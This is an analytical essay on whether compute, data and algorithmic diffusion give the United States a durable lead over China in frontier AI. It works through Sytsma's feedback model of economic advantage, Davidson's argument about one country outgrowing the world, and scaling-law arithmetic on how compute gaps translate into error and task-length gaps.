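# Do data and compute create durable national leads in frontier AI?

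## What a national lead in AI is made of

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. According to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese companies have followed about seven months behind on average. No other country is close. Compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run their models, seems to explain much of the American lead. In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, the writer Dan Wang says that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China and that the best American developers are six to nine months ahead.

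Those two figures are hard to reconcile. If compute decided everything, a country with a seventh of the stock should trail by more than a few months, but if compute counted for little, Chinese developers should have caught up at least once by now. It is similarly unclear how much data, which developers also amass in bulk, contributes to a lead. These questions matter for policy because a government that expects its stocks of chips and data to keep it ahead has reason to withhold chips from its rival, and may think it can slow down for the sake of safety without losing its lead. It will reason differently about both if it expects the rival to catch up anyway.

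The largest American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The main Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to theirs. Nvidia, an American firm, designs the most powerful AI chips, and Huawei is the biggest Chinese supplier. The US government restricts exports to China of the best chips and the machines that make them. Developers in other countries are further behind. For example, Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, below the 139.3 of DeepSeek's R1, released four months earlier. A two-country duopoly is a field in which only American and Chinese developers work at or near the frontier.

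### How developers build a frontier model

A model is a network of simple units in many layers, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Its abilities come from training, not from hand-written instructions. An algorithm shows the model examples and, when the model gets one wrong, shifts the weights a little to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages that use quite different resources.

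Teams first collect text and images from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest to a standard format, which can take a lot of human labour. In pretraining, the model then learns from billions or trillions of these examples. A language model does this mostly by predicting the next piece of a text. Pretraining occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It produces a base model, which has a great deal of general knowledge but is not yet much use to a customer.

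Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples of good work and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm reinforces the behaviour that earns rewards. Sometimes people supply the reward by judging answers, but in mathematics or programming a computer can often check the result, so the model can practise without a person reviewing each attempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this stage as moderately compute-intensive and very labour-intensive, though synthetic data (training data generated by models rather than people) is reducing the labour.

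Inference, which means running the finished model, has become another source of ability. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This takes more compute per question, and training them to reason well also takes more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra compute during inference, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models, more data and more pretraining.

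This shift changes which input is scarce in a contest between countries. Chinese companies have the same access to the public web as American ones, as the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, points out, so it gives neither side an edge. Reinforcement learning uses tasks, checks and expert judgement that a developer has to make or buy. It also uses a great deal of inference, which needs chips.

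### The four inputs

Building a frontier model takes data, compute, algorithms and skilled people, and most of the money goes to compute. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, with 42% going to compute for research and training and 28% to compute for inference. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent a thirtieth of that or less but divided it similarly, according to the accounts they published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Compute of both kinds took 57% of MiniMax's spending and 62% of Z.ai's, while staff took 15% and 23% respectively.

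AI companies spend only a small share of their research compute on the final training runs of the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts that share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The rest pays for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A follower that can learn which ideas worked may avoid paying for the ones that failed. If followers do save money this way, they should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs than the leader does. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is only slightly higher. MiniMax's figure also depends on a rough estimate for its video models, without which its share drops to about 12%. Three companies are too few to settle the point, as Denain and Wu acknowledge.

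Algorithms are the input to AI that spreads most easily. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that give the same capability for less compute. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the savings from better methods, so a method that halves the compute a developer needs doubles its effective compute. Everyone who can read a paper can use the method it describes, unlike a chip, which serves one user at a time. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US Congress, describes how DeepSeek developed a version of attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant parts of its input, that needs less compute, and how Z.ai and other Chinese developers adopted it.

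Researchers also move between countries, though less freely than papers. IFP notes that China produces more science and engineering doctorates than the United States, and Chan that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at a leading AI conference in 2022. Yet the United States has the larger share of top talent, according to TIME. Freedom Frequency's essay suggests this is because Chinese researchers go there for the salaries, colleagues and greater access to compute. America's advantage in compute therefore helps it attract talent. The flow of researchers may be shrinking, however. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a finding from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI that far fewer AI experts now move to the United States.

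### Diminishing returns

An input has diminishing returns when each additional unit adds less than the one before. Suppose a model's score on some test rises by one point each time its developer doubles the compute. A leader with 8 units of compute is then three doublings, and so three points, ahead of a follower with 1. One more unit would raise the follower's score by a full point but the leader's by only about 0.17.

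With the same diminishing returns, the gap between leader and follower can narrow, hold steady or widen, depending on how fast each side's inputs grow. If the leader starts with 8 units of compute and the follower with 1, and both add one unit a year, after seven years the leader will have 15 units and the follower 8, and the gap will have shrunk from three points to 0.9. If each side instead doubles its compute every year, the gap stays at three points indefinitely, and the follower reaches every level three years after the leader. If the leader quadruples its compute each year while the follower doubles, the gap widens by a point a year.

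The leaders' inputs have grown very fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2024 and again in 2025. It also reports that the company has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending.

The lag is the time a follower needs to match a capability the leader has already shown. If Chinese compute also quadrupled every year, it would take about seventeen months to grow from a seventh of America's stock to today's American level, however capability scales with compute. The measured lag is about half that or less. This estimate is crude because it applies one company's growth rate to a whole country and assumes that everything depends on compute. Still, it suggests that Chinese developers gain from something other than their own chips, or that the national ratio overstates the difference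 in the compute that goes into the models.

### Whether a lead exists, lasts and matters

Discussions of an AI race often conflate three questions, the first of which is whether there is a lead at all. In April 2026 Rogelberg reported Stanford's finding that China had nearly closed the gap in AI chatbot performance and was ahead in patents, publications and robot installations. In November Wang called the American lead in models undisputed. Both can be right, because a gap in points is different from a gap in months. A few points between two models may amount to half a year when test scores rise slowly, but only weeks when they rise quickly.

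A national lead is durable, whatever its present size, if the country's own advantages sustain or widen it after the initial head start ends. The essay *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes how Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors eroded as rivals copied the methods and further gains became harder to win, and it examines what would have to be true for AI to break this pattern. A steady lag is not enough to show that a lead is durable. If rivals stay seven months behind year after year, American advantages might be renewing the lead. It might equally be that each new method gives the US a few months' lead before it spreads, in which case the lead would vanish soon after new methods stopped coming.

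Having the best model first may matter less than how widely a country uses AI. In an interview with The Wire China, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding divides technological change into invention, the first practical application, and diffusion through a population of users, and argues that political leaders fixate on breakthroughs and neglect diffusion. An interview published by Stanford HAI on earlier industrial revolutions makes the same case, that technologies with uses throughout the economy change countries' relative growth slowly, as they spread. On this view, a seven-month lead in the best model is nearly irrelevant to national power. The argument is strong for electricity or machine tools, but it would be weaker for AI if the best models did much of the work of building their successors, because a lead of a few months could then grow. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in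 the answer, holds that democracies must lead in both developing and deploying AI.

### Firms, countries and users

A country with several strong developers can lose any one of them and stay ahead, so its lead can last longer than any single firm's. On Epoch AI's index, the top score passed from xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 to OpenAI's GPT-5 in August and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro in November. The margins were small and no company led for long, but the lead stayed American.

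A country's total AI compute is a poor guide to how much any one model received. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped American developers together probably used under half. Those developers also use much of their compute to serve customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that AI capability depends on how much compute a single project can gather, so China could catch up by pooling its chips better than the United States does. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect individual training runs less than they affect a country's whole AI ecosystem. Even without pooling, a country short of chips may still produce a few excellent models but then struggle to run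 enough experiments or serve enough customers.

A country can also lead in AI models without leading in their use, and the United States and China are harder to rank on use. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans use AI, compared with 15.4% of working-age Chinese. Because China's population is so much larger, it still has about 150 million users to America's 58 million. Chan describes a Chinese policy built around putting AI into factories, hospitals and public services, and notes that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, introducing Ding's work, argues that China is much worse at spreading technology through its economy than is usually assumed. The disagreement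 is partly about timing, since plans and downloads come before gains in productivity.

American and Chinese AI firms also concentrate on different industries. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, reproduces part of a RAND study of AI developers in both countries. Only about a fifth of the firms in either country build general models of the kind that appear in rankings. American firms cluster in software, health care, scientific research and cybersecurity, and Chinese firms in robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing, transport and energy. If data from factories and vehicles turns out to matter for later models, China's position in those industries could help it develop frontier AI as well as apply it.

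### What kinds of evidence exist

Economic models can show when a lead would grow or fade, but not whether those conditions hold. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's error from its compute, size and data. They can estimate how much having less compute increases that error, but error in predicting text doesn't directly measure how good a model is at useful work. Training experiments come closest to showing cause and effect because researchers can change the data and hold the rest fixed, but they usually use models far smaller than those at the frontier.

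Chip counts show how many chips there are but little about how well anyone uses them. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, measure the lag directly, but only for models that outsiders can access and abilities that a test can capture. Case studies of how methods and researchers move between companies can explain why a lag stayed short in one instance, but they generalise poorly. All of this evidence comes from a few years in which the leading developers' compute kept growing, so nobody has yet seen what happens to the lag when that growth stops.

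## Economic models of when a lead grows or fades

Economic models show when a steady lag comes from the leader's lasting advantages and when it comes only from new methods that rivals keep copying.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) starts with a simple case in which a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning it absorbs what the leader has worked out. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap every month. Suppose the leader gains 10 points of capability a month, the follower's own research yields 2, and diffusion closes a tenth of the gap. When the gap reaches 80 points, diffusion adds 8 points a month, so both sides advance by 10 and the follower stays eight months behind for as long as those speeds last. The leader can keep this lead without a growing advantage, as long as it does research faster than the follower would alone.

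If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, and in this example it takes sixteen months to close the eight-month gap. Gan sets the model so that a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch up with a leader that has halted, which implies that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. The six and twelve months are AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, so the 81% is no more reliable than they are.

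### A lead that feeds itself

In this simple case, being ahead does not make the leader faster. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a February 2026 report by the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma, covers the case where it does. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a regime in which an early lead in AI reinforces itself. Gaps in productivity and income keep widening, and the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. A first-mover advantage, by contrast, is a head start of limited length. Sytsma's concept concerns income and leaves out military force, so it is narrower than the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which means superiority great enough for complete world domination.

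Sytsma assumes that both sides have, or are about to have, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a person can. The model has a leader and a follower, and three gaps between them. The technology gap, x, is the difference in how good their AI systems are. The deployment gap, z, is the difference in how far each has put AI to work in its economy, and the hardware gap, h, is the difference in the capacity to run it. Each gap is a difference of logarithms, so 0 means parity, 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. A dot over a letter stands for its change per year:

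ẋ = φ + λx · x + β · (the smaller of z and h)

ż = ξ + ρ · x + λz · z − τ · (the excess of z over h, if any)

ḣ = ψ + μ · y + λh · h

If investment responds quickly to productivity, the income gap, y, equals the technology gap plus the gap in the AI that each side has running. The gap in running AI is z when there is enough hardware and h when there is not.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
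|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's head start in technology, deployment and hardware, which fades after 3 to 24 months | 0 to 1 |
| λx | What a technology gap does by itself: negative if copying closes it, positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast a deployment gap closes by itself, as markets fill up and rivals imitate | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap closes by itself, as the follower builds factories and data centres | −0.37 to −0.10 |
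| β | How much wider use improves the technology, through data and experience | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much an income lead speeds up the growth of the hardware lead | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The model uses three more numbers to convert the gaps into income: capital's share of output (0.3), the rate at which capital wears out (7 to 12% a year), and the output of an AI worker relative to a human one (1 to 16 times). Data enters the model through β, because a country that uses AI more widely collects more of the experience that improves AI. Compute enters through the hardware equation.

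### Two conditions for a growing gap

If λx is positive, the technology gap widens by itself, and no values of the other parameters within Sytsma's ranges can return the two sides to parity. If λx is negative, a lead can still grow, but only through feedback between one gap and another.

When hardware is plentiful, the loop joins technology and deployment. A technology gap of 1 supports a deployment gap of ρ divided by the size of λz, because at that point the push from better technology balances the natural closing of the gap. A deployment gap of 1 likewise supports a technology gap of β divided by the size of λx. Going once round the loop therefore multiplies a gap by βρ / (λx · λz). If that number exceeds 1, the lead grows, so the condition is

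βρ > λx · λz

Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. When hardware is scarce, the leader cannot deploy as much AI as it would like, and the loop runs through money instead. Better technology brings in income, which pays for hardware, which allows more deployment, which improves the technology. The lead grows if

βμ > λx · (λh + μ)

Sytsma's "stable gap" example, one of several sets of illustrative values, shows how much the supply of hardware can matter. All three λ values are −0.15, so each gap alone would halve in a little under five years. β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, βρ (0.08) exceeds λx · λz (0.0225), so the lead grows by about 13% a year in logarithms. At that rate, a twofold lead becomes fourfold in roughly five years and sixteenfold in ten.

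With scarce hardware, βμ is only 0.01, which is less than the other side of the condition, −0.15 × (−0.15 + 0.05) = 0.015, so the lead fades. It fades extremely slowly, with a half-life of about 32 years. A leader that started 28% ahead in both technology and hardware would have an income lead of about 65% at first and about 43% after two decades. This is convergence in Sytsma's terms, but the lead lasts long enough that any government making plans should count it as durable.

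The growing phase in this example could not last either, because with these values the leader's deployment gap would soon be more than three times its hardware gap, and scarcity would set in. Gaining a decisive advantage this way requires hardware to keep up, and this is where a country's ability to build chips and data centres matters most.

It is harder to say which condition applies to the United States and China now. In the model, hardware is scarce when the leader's advantage in deployment exceeds its advantage in hardware, however many chips either side has. The United States has roughly seven times China's compute, while the share of its working-age people who use AI is less than twice China's. By that crude comparison, hardware is plentiful in the model's sense, even if every American developer wants more. The growth of the American lead would then depend on β and ρ, and Sytsma acknowledges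 that there is no historical evidence for either.

The speed of copying matters just as much. At Sytsma's fastest diffusion rate (λx = −0.30), a technology gap halves in 2.3 years. In Gan's calibration, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month, which halves it in six and a half months. The two models define capability differently and neither rate was measured, but the choice between them can reverse the result. In the stable-gap example with plentiful hardware, the lead fades instead of growing if copying alone would halve the technology gap in fifteen months or less. The lag between American and Chinese models is only seven months, which makes copying that fast plausible.

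### The simulations

Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges in the table and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating twenty years each time. The runs covered four lengths of head start and two speeds of investment, with 500 runs for each combination.

About 21% of the runs converged towards parity. In another 28%, the gap grew, but so slowly that after twenty years the leader's income averaged only about 30% more than the follower's, less than in the "fading" example above. In the remaining 51%, or 2,024 runs, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's. To reach that ratio from parity in twenty years, the leader's income has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

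Self-reinforcing technology (a positive λx) was present in 1,942 of those 2,024 runs (96%). Of the other 82, the loop from income to hardware produced 80 and the development flywheel only two, because deployment usually ran into a hardware shortage before the flywheel could take effect. According to Sytsma's essay on the report, the median run took about 10 years to reach the hundredfold gap with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it.

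A longer head start made the outcomes more extreme but hardly changed whether the gap grew or faded. With fast investment, the share of hundredfold outcomes rose from 46% after a three-month head start to 62% after a two-year one, while the share that converged stayed near 20%. Because the equations are linear, the same parameters determine whether a gap of any size grows or fades, so no lead can become self-sustaining merely by being large. Slow investment delayed the divergence but did not prevent it.

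These shares depend on the assumed range for λx, so they should not be read as probabilities. The simulations draw λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes five in eight draws positive by assumption. That gives about 2,500 runs with self-reinforcing technology, of which nearly four in five reached the hundredfold gap. Of the 1,500 or so runs with technology that diffuses, about one in eighteen reached it and more than half converged. For anyone who thinks copying will outpace self-improvement, the relevant figure is therefore one in eighteen rather than the overall 51%.

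The top of the range rests on several assumptions. Software progress in AI has recently been equivalent to doubling compute every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. Sytsma supposes that automated research would make this four times as fast, that half of software progress counts towards the quality of a country's technology, and that the leader keeps a quarter of its extra speed despite copying by others. The extra speed is three times the current rate, so the result is 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.5. If the leader kept only a tenth of the extra speed, the figure would be about 0.2. The calculation also assumes that only the leader automates its research. Automation may not be enough in any case, because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes it from a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems speed up progress without any growth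 in labour or training compute. Estimating λx in practice requires evidence about AI-assisted research that the model does not contain.

The ranges for β and ρ also make the flywheel condition easy to meet. Since each averages 0.5, their product is usually far larger than λx · λz, and the condition holds in roughly six random draws out of seven even when technology diffuses. A shortage of hardware kept most of those runs from exploding. If the true values of β and ρ are near 0.1, as in Sytsma's pessimistic "scaling wall" example (β = 0.05, ρ = 0.1), leads fade in a few years whether or not hardware is plentiful.

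Other assumptions are harder to quantify. One is that AI replaces human labour perfectly, so the leader never runs out of workers. Sytsma tested a version where people remain necessary and found that decisive advantages were still possible, although extra deployment then adds less to income and the loops are weaker until AI does most of the work. The model also assumes that there are only two blocs, with no allies, third countries or trade in goods, and that the AI always does what its owners intend. Sytsma also points out that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, gaps that grow without limit in the linear model would instead level off at a very large but finite size.

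*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the United States and China and produces a more even contest. The United States keeps a stable lead in output as long as AI mainly assists workers. Once AI agents produce goods and services independently, growth depends on how many agents a country has and how capable they are, and China may narrow the gap or overtake the United States. That result requires Chinese agents to multiply and improve at an accelerating pace, which a shortage of chips could prevent. Even so, the country with the best models today need not be the leader in Sytsma's equations.

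### What a follower can do about it

Sytsma also tested how much a follower could achieve by acting once the leader's income had reached five times its own. One package, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced compute and slows its construction of new capacity. Another, ecosystem containment, is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries through technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access.

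When technology was not self-reinforcing, strong denial prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs that would otherwise have reached it, and weak denial did so in 30%. When technology was self-reinforcing, those figures fell to 12% and 3%. Strong containment prevented 19% of hundredfold gaps when technology was not self-reinforcing and fewer than 1% when it was. Acting earlier tended to work better than acting more strongly. Strong denial succeeded against self-reinforcing technology about a quarter of the time if the follower acted while the gap was still small.

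The contrast between the two mechanisms comes partly from how Sytsma represented the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, a small change to a value that may be as high as 0.50. A policy that actually interrupted the leader's research would look more effective. The 93% success rate in the slower cases also comes from only about eighty runs, and it assumes a follower that can cut off the leader's chips. The United States, the current leader, holds that power, so the 93% rate is very weak evidence of what China could do to stop an American lead from growing.

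### How older technologies spread

Economists generally expect technology to diffuse. Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) estimated when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies over two centuries and found an average delay of 45 years after invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo's *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* extended the approach to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and solar power. The average delay was 41 years overall, but 51 years for the telephone, 14 for personal computers and two for fourth-generation mobile networks.

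A country can adopt a technology without using it heavily. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that rich and poor countries had converged in how soon they adopted technologies but diverged in how widely they used them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies 53% as intensively as advanced ones on average. These findings support Sytsma's decision to separate the technology gap from the deployment gap, since the first can close while the second stays open. However, Fink and colleagues also estimate that developing economies use fourth-generation networks about a third more intensively than advanced ones. Their estimates cover only three technologies from after 1990.

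Historical data also provide a rough check on Sytsma's numbers. In Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, countries' use of a typical technology converged at 4% a year, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. The slowest convergence in Sytsma's deployment range is 9% a year, which Sytsma uses for technologies that need a lot of infrastructure. Followers in the simulations therefore catch up faster than the long-run average. However, that average includes many poor countries, and China today has far more engineers and capital than most of them ever had.

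The larger limitation is that this research measures the use of technologies. A country can cover its population with a mobile network while importing all the equipment, so a short adoption delay does not show that it could have built the technology itself. A frontier AI lead is a lead in production, where diffusion means that a rival learns to make something as good. Two centuries of adoption data contain little about that kind of diffusion.

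*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models AI developers who divide their investment among abilities such as mathematics and coding to win comparisons against rivals' models. When extra investment brings diminishing returns, the top developers can end up close together. The public rankings and usage data in the paper fit this result, with developers improving most in the categories where they lagged. But the paper studies firms, not countries, and it measures how often one model beats another, which need not track the lag in months.

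Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no finish line and that competitors can and will reproduce whatever the leader builds, as the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons four years after the United States. This is a strong objection to the idea of a single decisive breakthrough, but a weaker one to Sytsma's slower loops, in which the follower may copy the leader's technology and still fall behind because it cannot afford as much hardware.

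### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers the more extreme possibility that the leading AI country might come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. He presents the argument as speculative.

Economies have recently grown exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same exponential rate, one that starts eight times the size of the other stays eight times the size. AGI and capable robots could change this, because a country could spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output. If growth accelerated in this way, an initial lead in size would widen automatically. Davidson illustrates this with an equation in which an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. If one country starts out twice as large as another,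 then by the time the smaller has doubled, the larger has become infinite in the equation. Real growth would run into physical constraints, and Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much at all.

Trade makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade freely grow as one bloc. A country with a quarter of world output, like the United States, could not outgrow the rest until its share passed half. Davidson thinks this is possible, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already exceed half. No country is self-sufficient, and semiconductors in particular depend on production steps carried out in different countries. A leader that cut itself off from trade might see its output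 fall temporarily to a third of its previous level. Davidson expects that a country growing fast enough to recover within a few years, or even weeks, might accept the loss, or threaten to cut itself off to obtain favourable terms of trade.

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover each technology, whereas others can buy it, take it apart, steal it or train their own models on its outputs. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories, raw materials and workers are there. An American system might help a German factory build better robots, which would then be in Germany. To outgrow the world, the leader would have to block many such profitable sales, which would take a large and well-coordinated government effort. Davidson thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the United States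 and its allies that extends today's chip controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. Space could make a temporary lead permanent, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth and the first country to capture much of the rest might keep it.

A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that diffusion would slow sharply once AI systems did the research. Spies would have nobody to recruit because no human employees would know the important secrets, and stopping AI systems from leaking would be easier than silencing a whole industry. The commenter thinks even a small country could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or embargoed it. This argument does not address Davidson's point about goods, which buyers can still take apart. The commenter also assumes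 that AI research becomes self-reinforcing, as it did in 96% of Sytsma's hundredfold runs.

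## What scaling laws imply for a country with less compute

Economic models have to assume how much extra compute improves a country's AI. Researchers who train models can measure it, at least for pretraining, and since 2020 they have summarised their results in scaling laws of the form

error = floor + a · C^−b

C is training compute. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. Researchers fit a and b to their measurements.

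The error measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes the calculation, which takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then averages the results. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 40% would have an error of 0.92. Developers also call this number loss or log-perplexity.

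### How much a tenfold advantage buys

The exponent b sets how quickly returns diminish. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., OpenAI, 2020) gave the first influential estimate for language models, 0.05 to 0.06. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, 2022) showed that developers had been building models too big for the amount of text they trained on. When model size and text grow together, b is about 0.155, so extra compute helps much more. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) lists five pairs of exponents for model size and data, three of them from 2026. Dividing each pair's product by its sum gives values of b between 0.10 and 0.18.

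| b | Cut in error above the floor from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve that error | Shrinkage of a tenfold leader's advantage in error after both sides grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 1,000,000 times | 29% |
| 0.10 | 21% | 1,000 times | 50% |
| 0.155 | 30% | 90 times | 66% |

Scaling laws imply that if a leader keeps ten times a follower's compute, the gap between their models' errors shrinks as both use more. Under these laws, a model's error is a floor plus a · C^−b, where C is its training compute. If the follower has compute C and the leader 10C, the gap is a · C^−b · (1 − 10^−b). In a common version of Hoffmann's law, a is 1,070, b is 0.155 and the floor is 1.7. A follower that trains with 10^25 operations then has an error of 1.84, and a leader that trains with 10^26 has an error of 1.80. If both increase their compute a thousandfold, the gap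 falls from 0.043 to 0.015.

The follower gets no closer in time, however, as long as both sides grow at the same pace.

Test scores can also show diminishing returns to spending on compute. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, calculated for an earlier generation of models that raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programming tasks solved from about 65% to 75%. A billion dollars would bring it to only about 80% and a trillion to 90%. When CSET wrote, the best results already exceeded those levels because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

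### The case for convergence

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a leading developer with one that spends only $1,000 on each model, year after year. Each year, hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. Only the leader also raises its spending, by a factor of 3.6 a year. Its effective compute therefore grows 14-fold a year, while the small developer's grows 3.9-fold.

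The gap in error widens at first and then closes. With Hoffmann's exponent, it peaks at about 0.2 a little over three years after the two start level. It falls to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty, although by then the leader has spent an enormous multiple of the small developer's budget. With Kaplan's exponent, the gap peaks after nine or ten years. The small developer's lag in time, however, grows every year. After ten years it reaches the error that the leader had after about five, so it is nearly five years behind even though its error is close to the leader's.

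China's compute is also growing, so the gap in error would close faster than in this example, where the developer has a fixed $1,000 budget. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on total compute, including American export controls, may not keep frontier capabilities out of reach, and that governments may need to target other inputs, such as data and algorithms.

This conclusion depends on small differences in error being unimportant. The paper tests this theoretically by calculating how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5% risk of being wrong. The amount is about 2.65 divided by the gap in their errors. In the earlier example, the judge would need about 60 pieces of text at a gap of 0.043 and 180 at 0.015, which is still less than a page.

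The measurements by Gundlach and colleagues are mixed. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, moved close to the best score overall. Among models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap looked constant or growing. They also restrict their claim to models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning or synthetic data, where a model can acquire skills that the text does not contain.

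### Which measures converge

Several of the same researchers returned to the question a year later in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They call a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between two developers disappears in the long run even though their compute grows at different exponential rates, and "mighty" if some gap remains.

They prove that every measure with an upper limit is meek, since both developers eventually approach the limit. Under some mild conditions, a measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This double logarithm rises only from 3.8 to 4.1 when compute increases a millionfold, from 10^20 to 10^26 operations.

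Their proofs cover a leader whose compute grows faster than the follower's. The table adds the simpler case in which one country always has ten times as much compute as the other.

| Measure | Effect of more compute | Gap at a constant tenfold ratio | Gap when the leader's compute grows faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Falls towards the floor | Closes | Closes |
| Score on a fixed test | Rises towards 100% | Closes | Closes |
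| "Nines" of reliability (90%, 99%, 99.9%) | Each fixed multiple of compute adds one nine | Stays the same | Widens |
| Length of task a model can finish | Each fixed multiple of compute multiplies the length | The leader's tasks stay the same multiple longer | The multiple grows |

The same model can therefore appear in two rows with opposite results. The leader and follower will both reach the maximum score of 100% on a test of one-hour programming tasks, but there is no maximum for someone who wants an agent to work alone for as long as possible.

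### Long tasks

Small differences in error matter more on long tasks because mistakes accumulate. Suppose a model must get every step of a task right and the steps are independent. The number of steps in the longest task it finishes half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. With a 1% error rate that is 69 steps, and halving the error rate doubles the length.

Suppose a leader with ten times the compute makes mistakes on 0.7% of steps and a follower on 1%, the gap Hoffmann's exponent would give if mistakes fell in proportion to prediction error. On a ten-step task they succeed 93% and 90% of the time, a difference few users would notice. On a 500-step task the leader succeeds about 3% of the time and the follower less than 1%. As both improve, the tasks that separate them get longer, but at any given success rate the leader can still handle tasks about 1.4 times as long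 as the follower can. Agents that notice and fix their own mistakes would weaken this effect.

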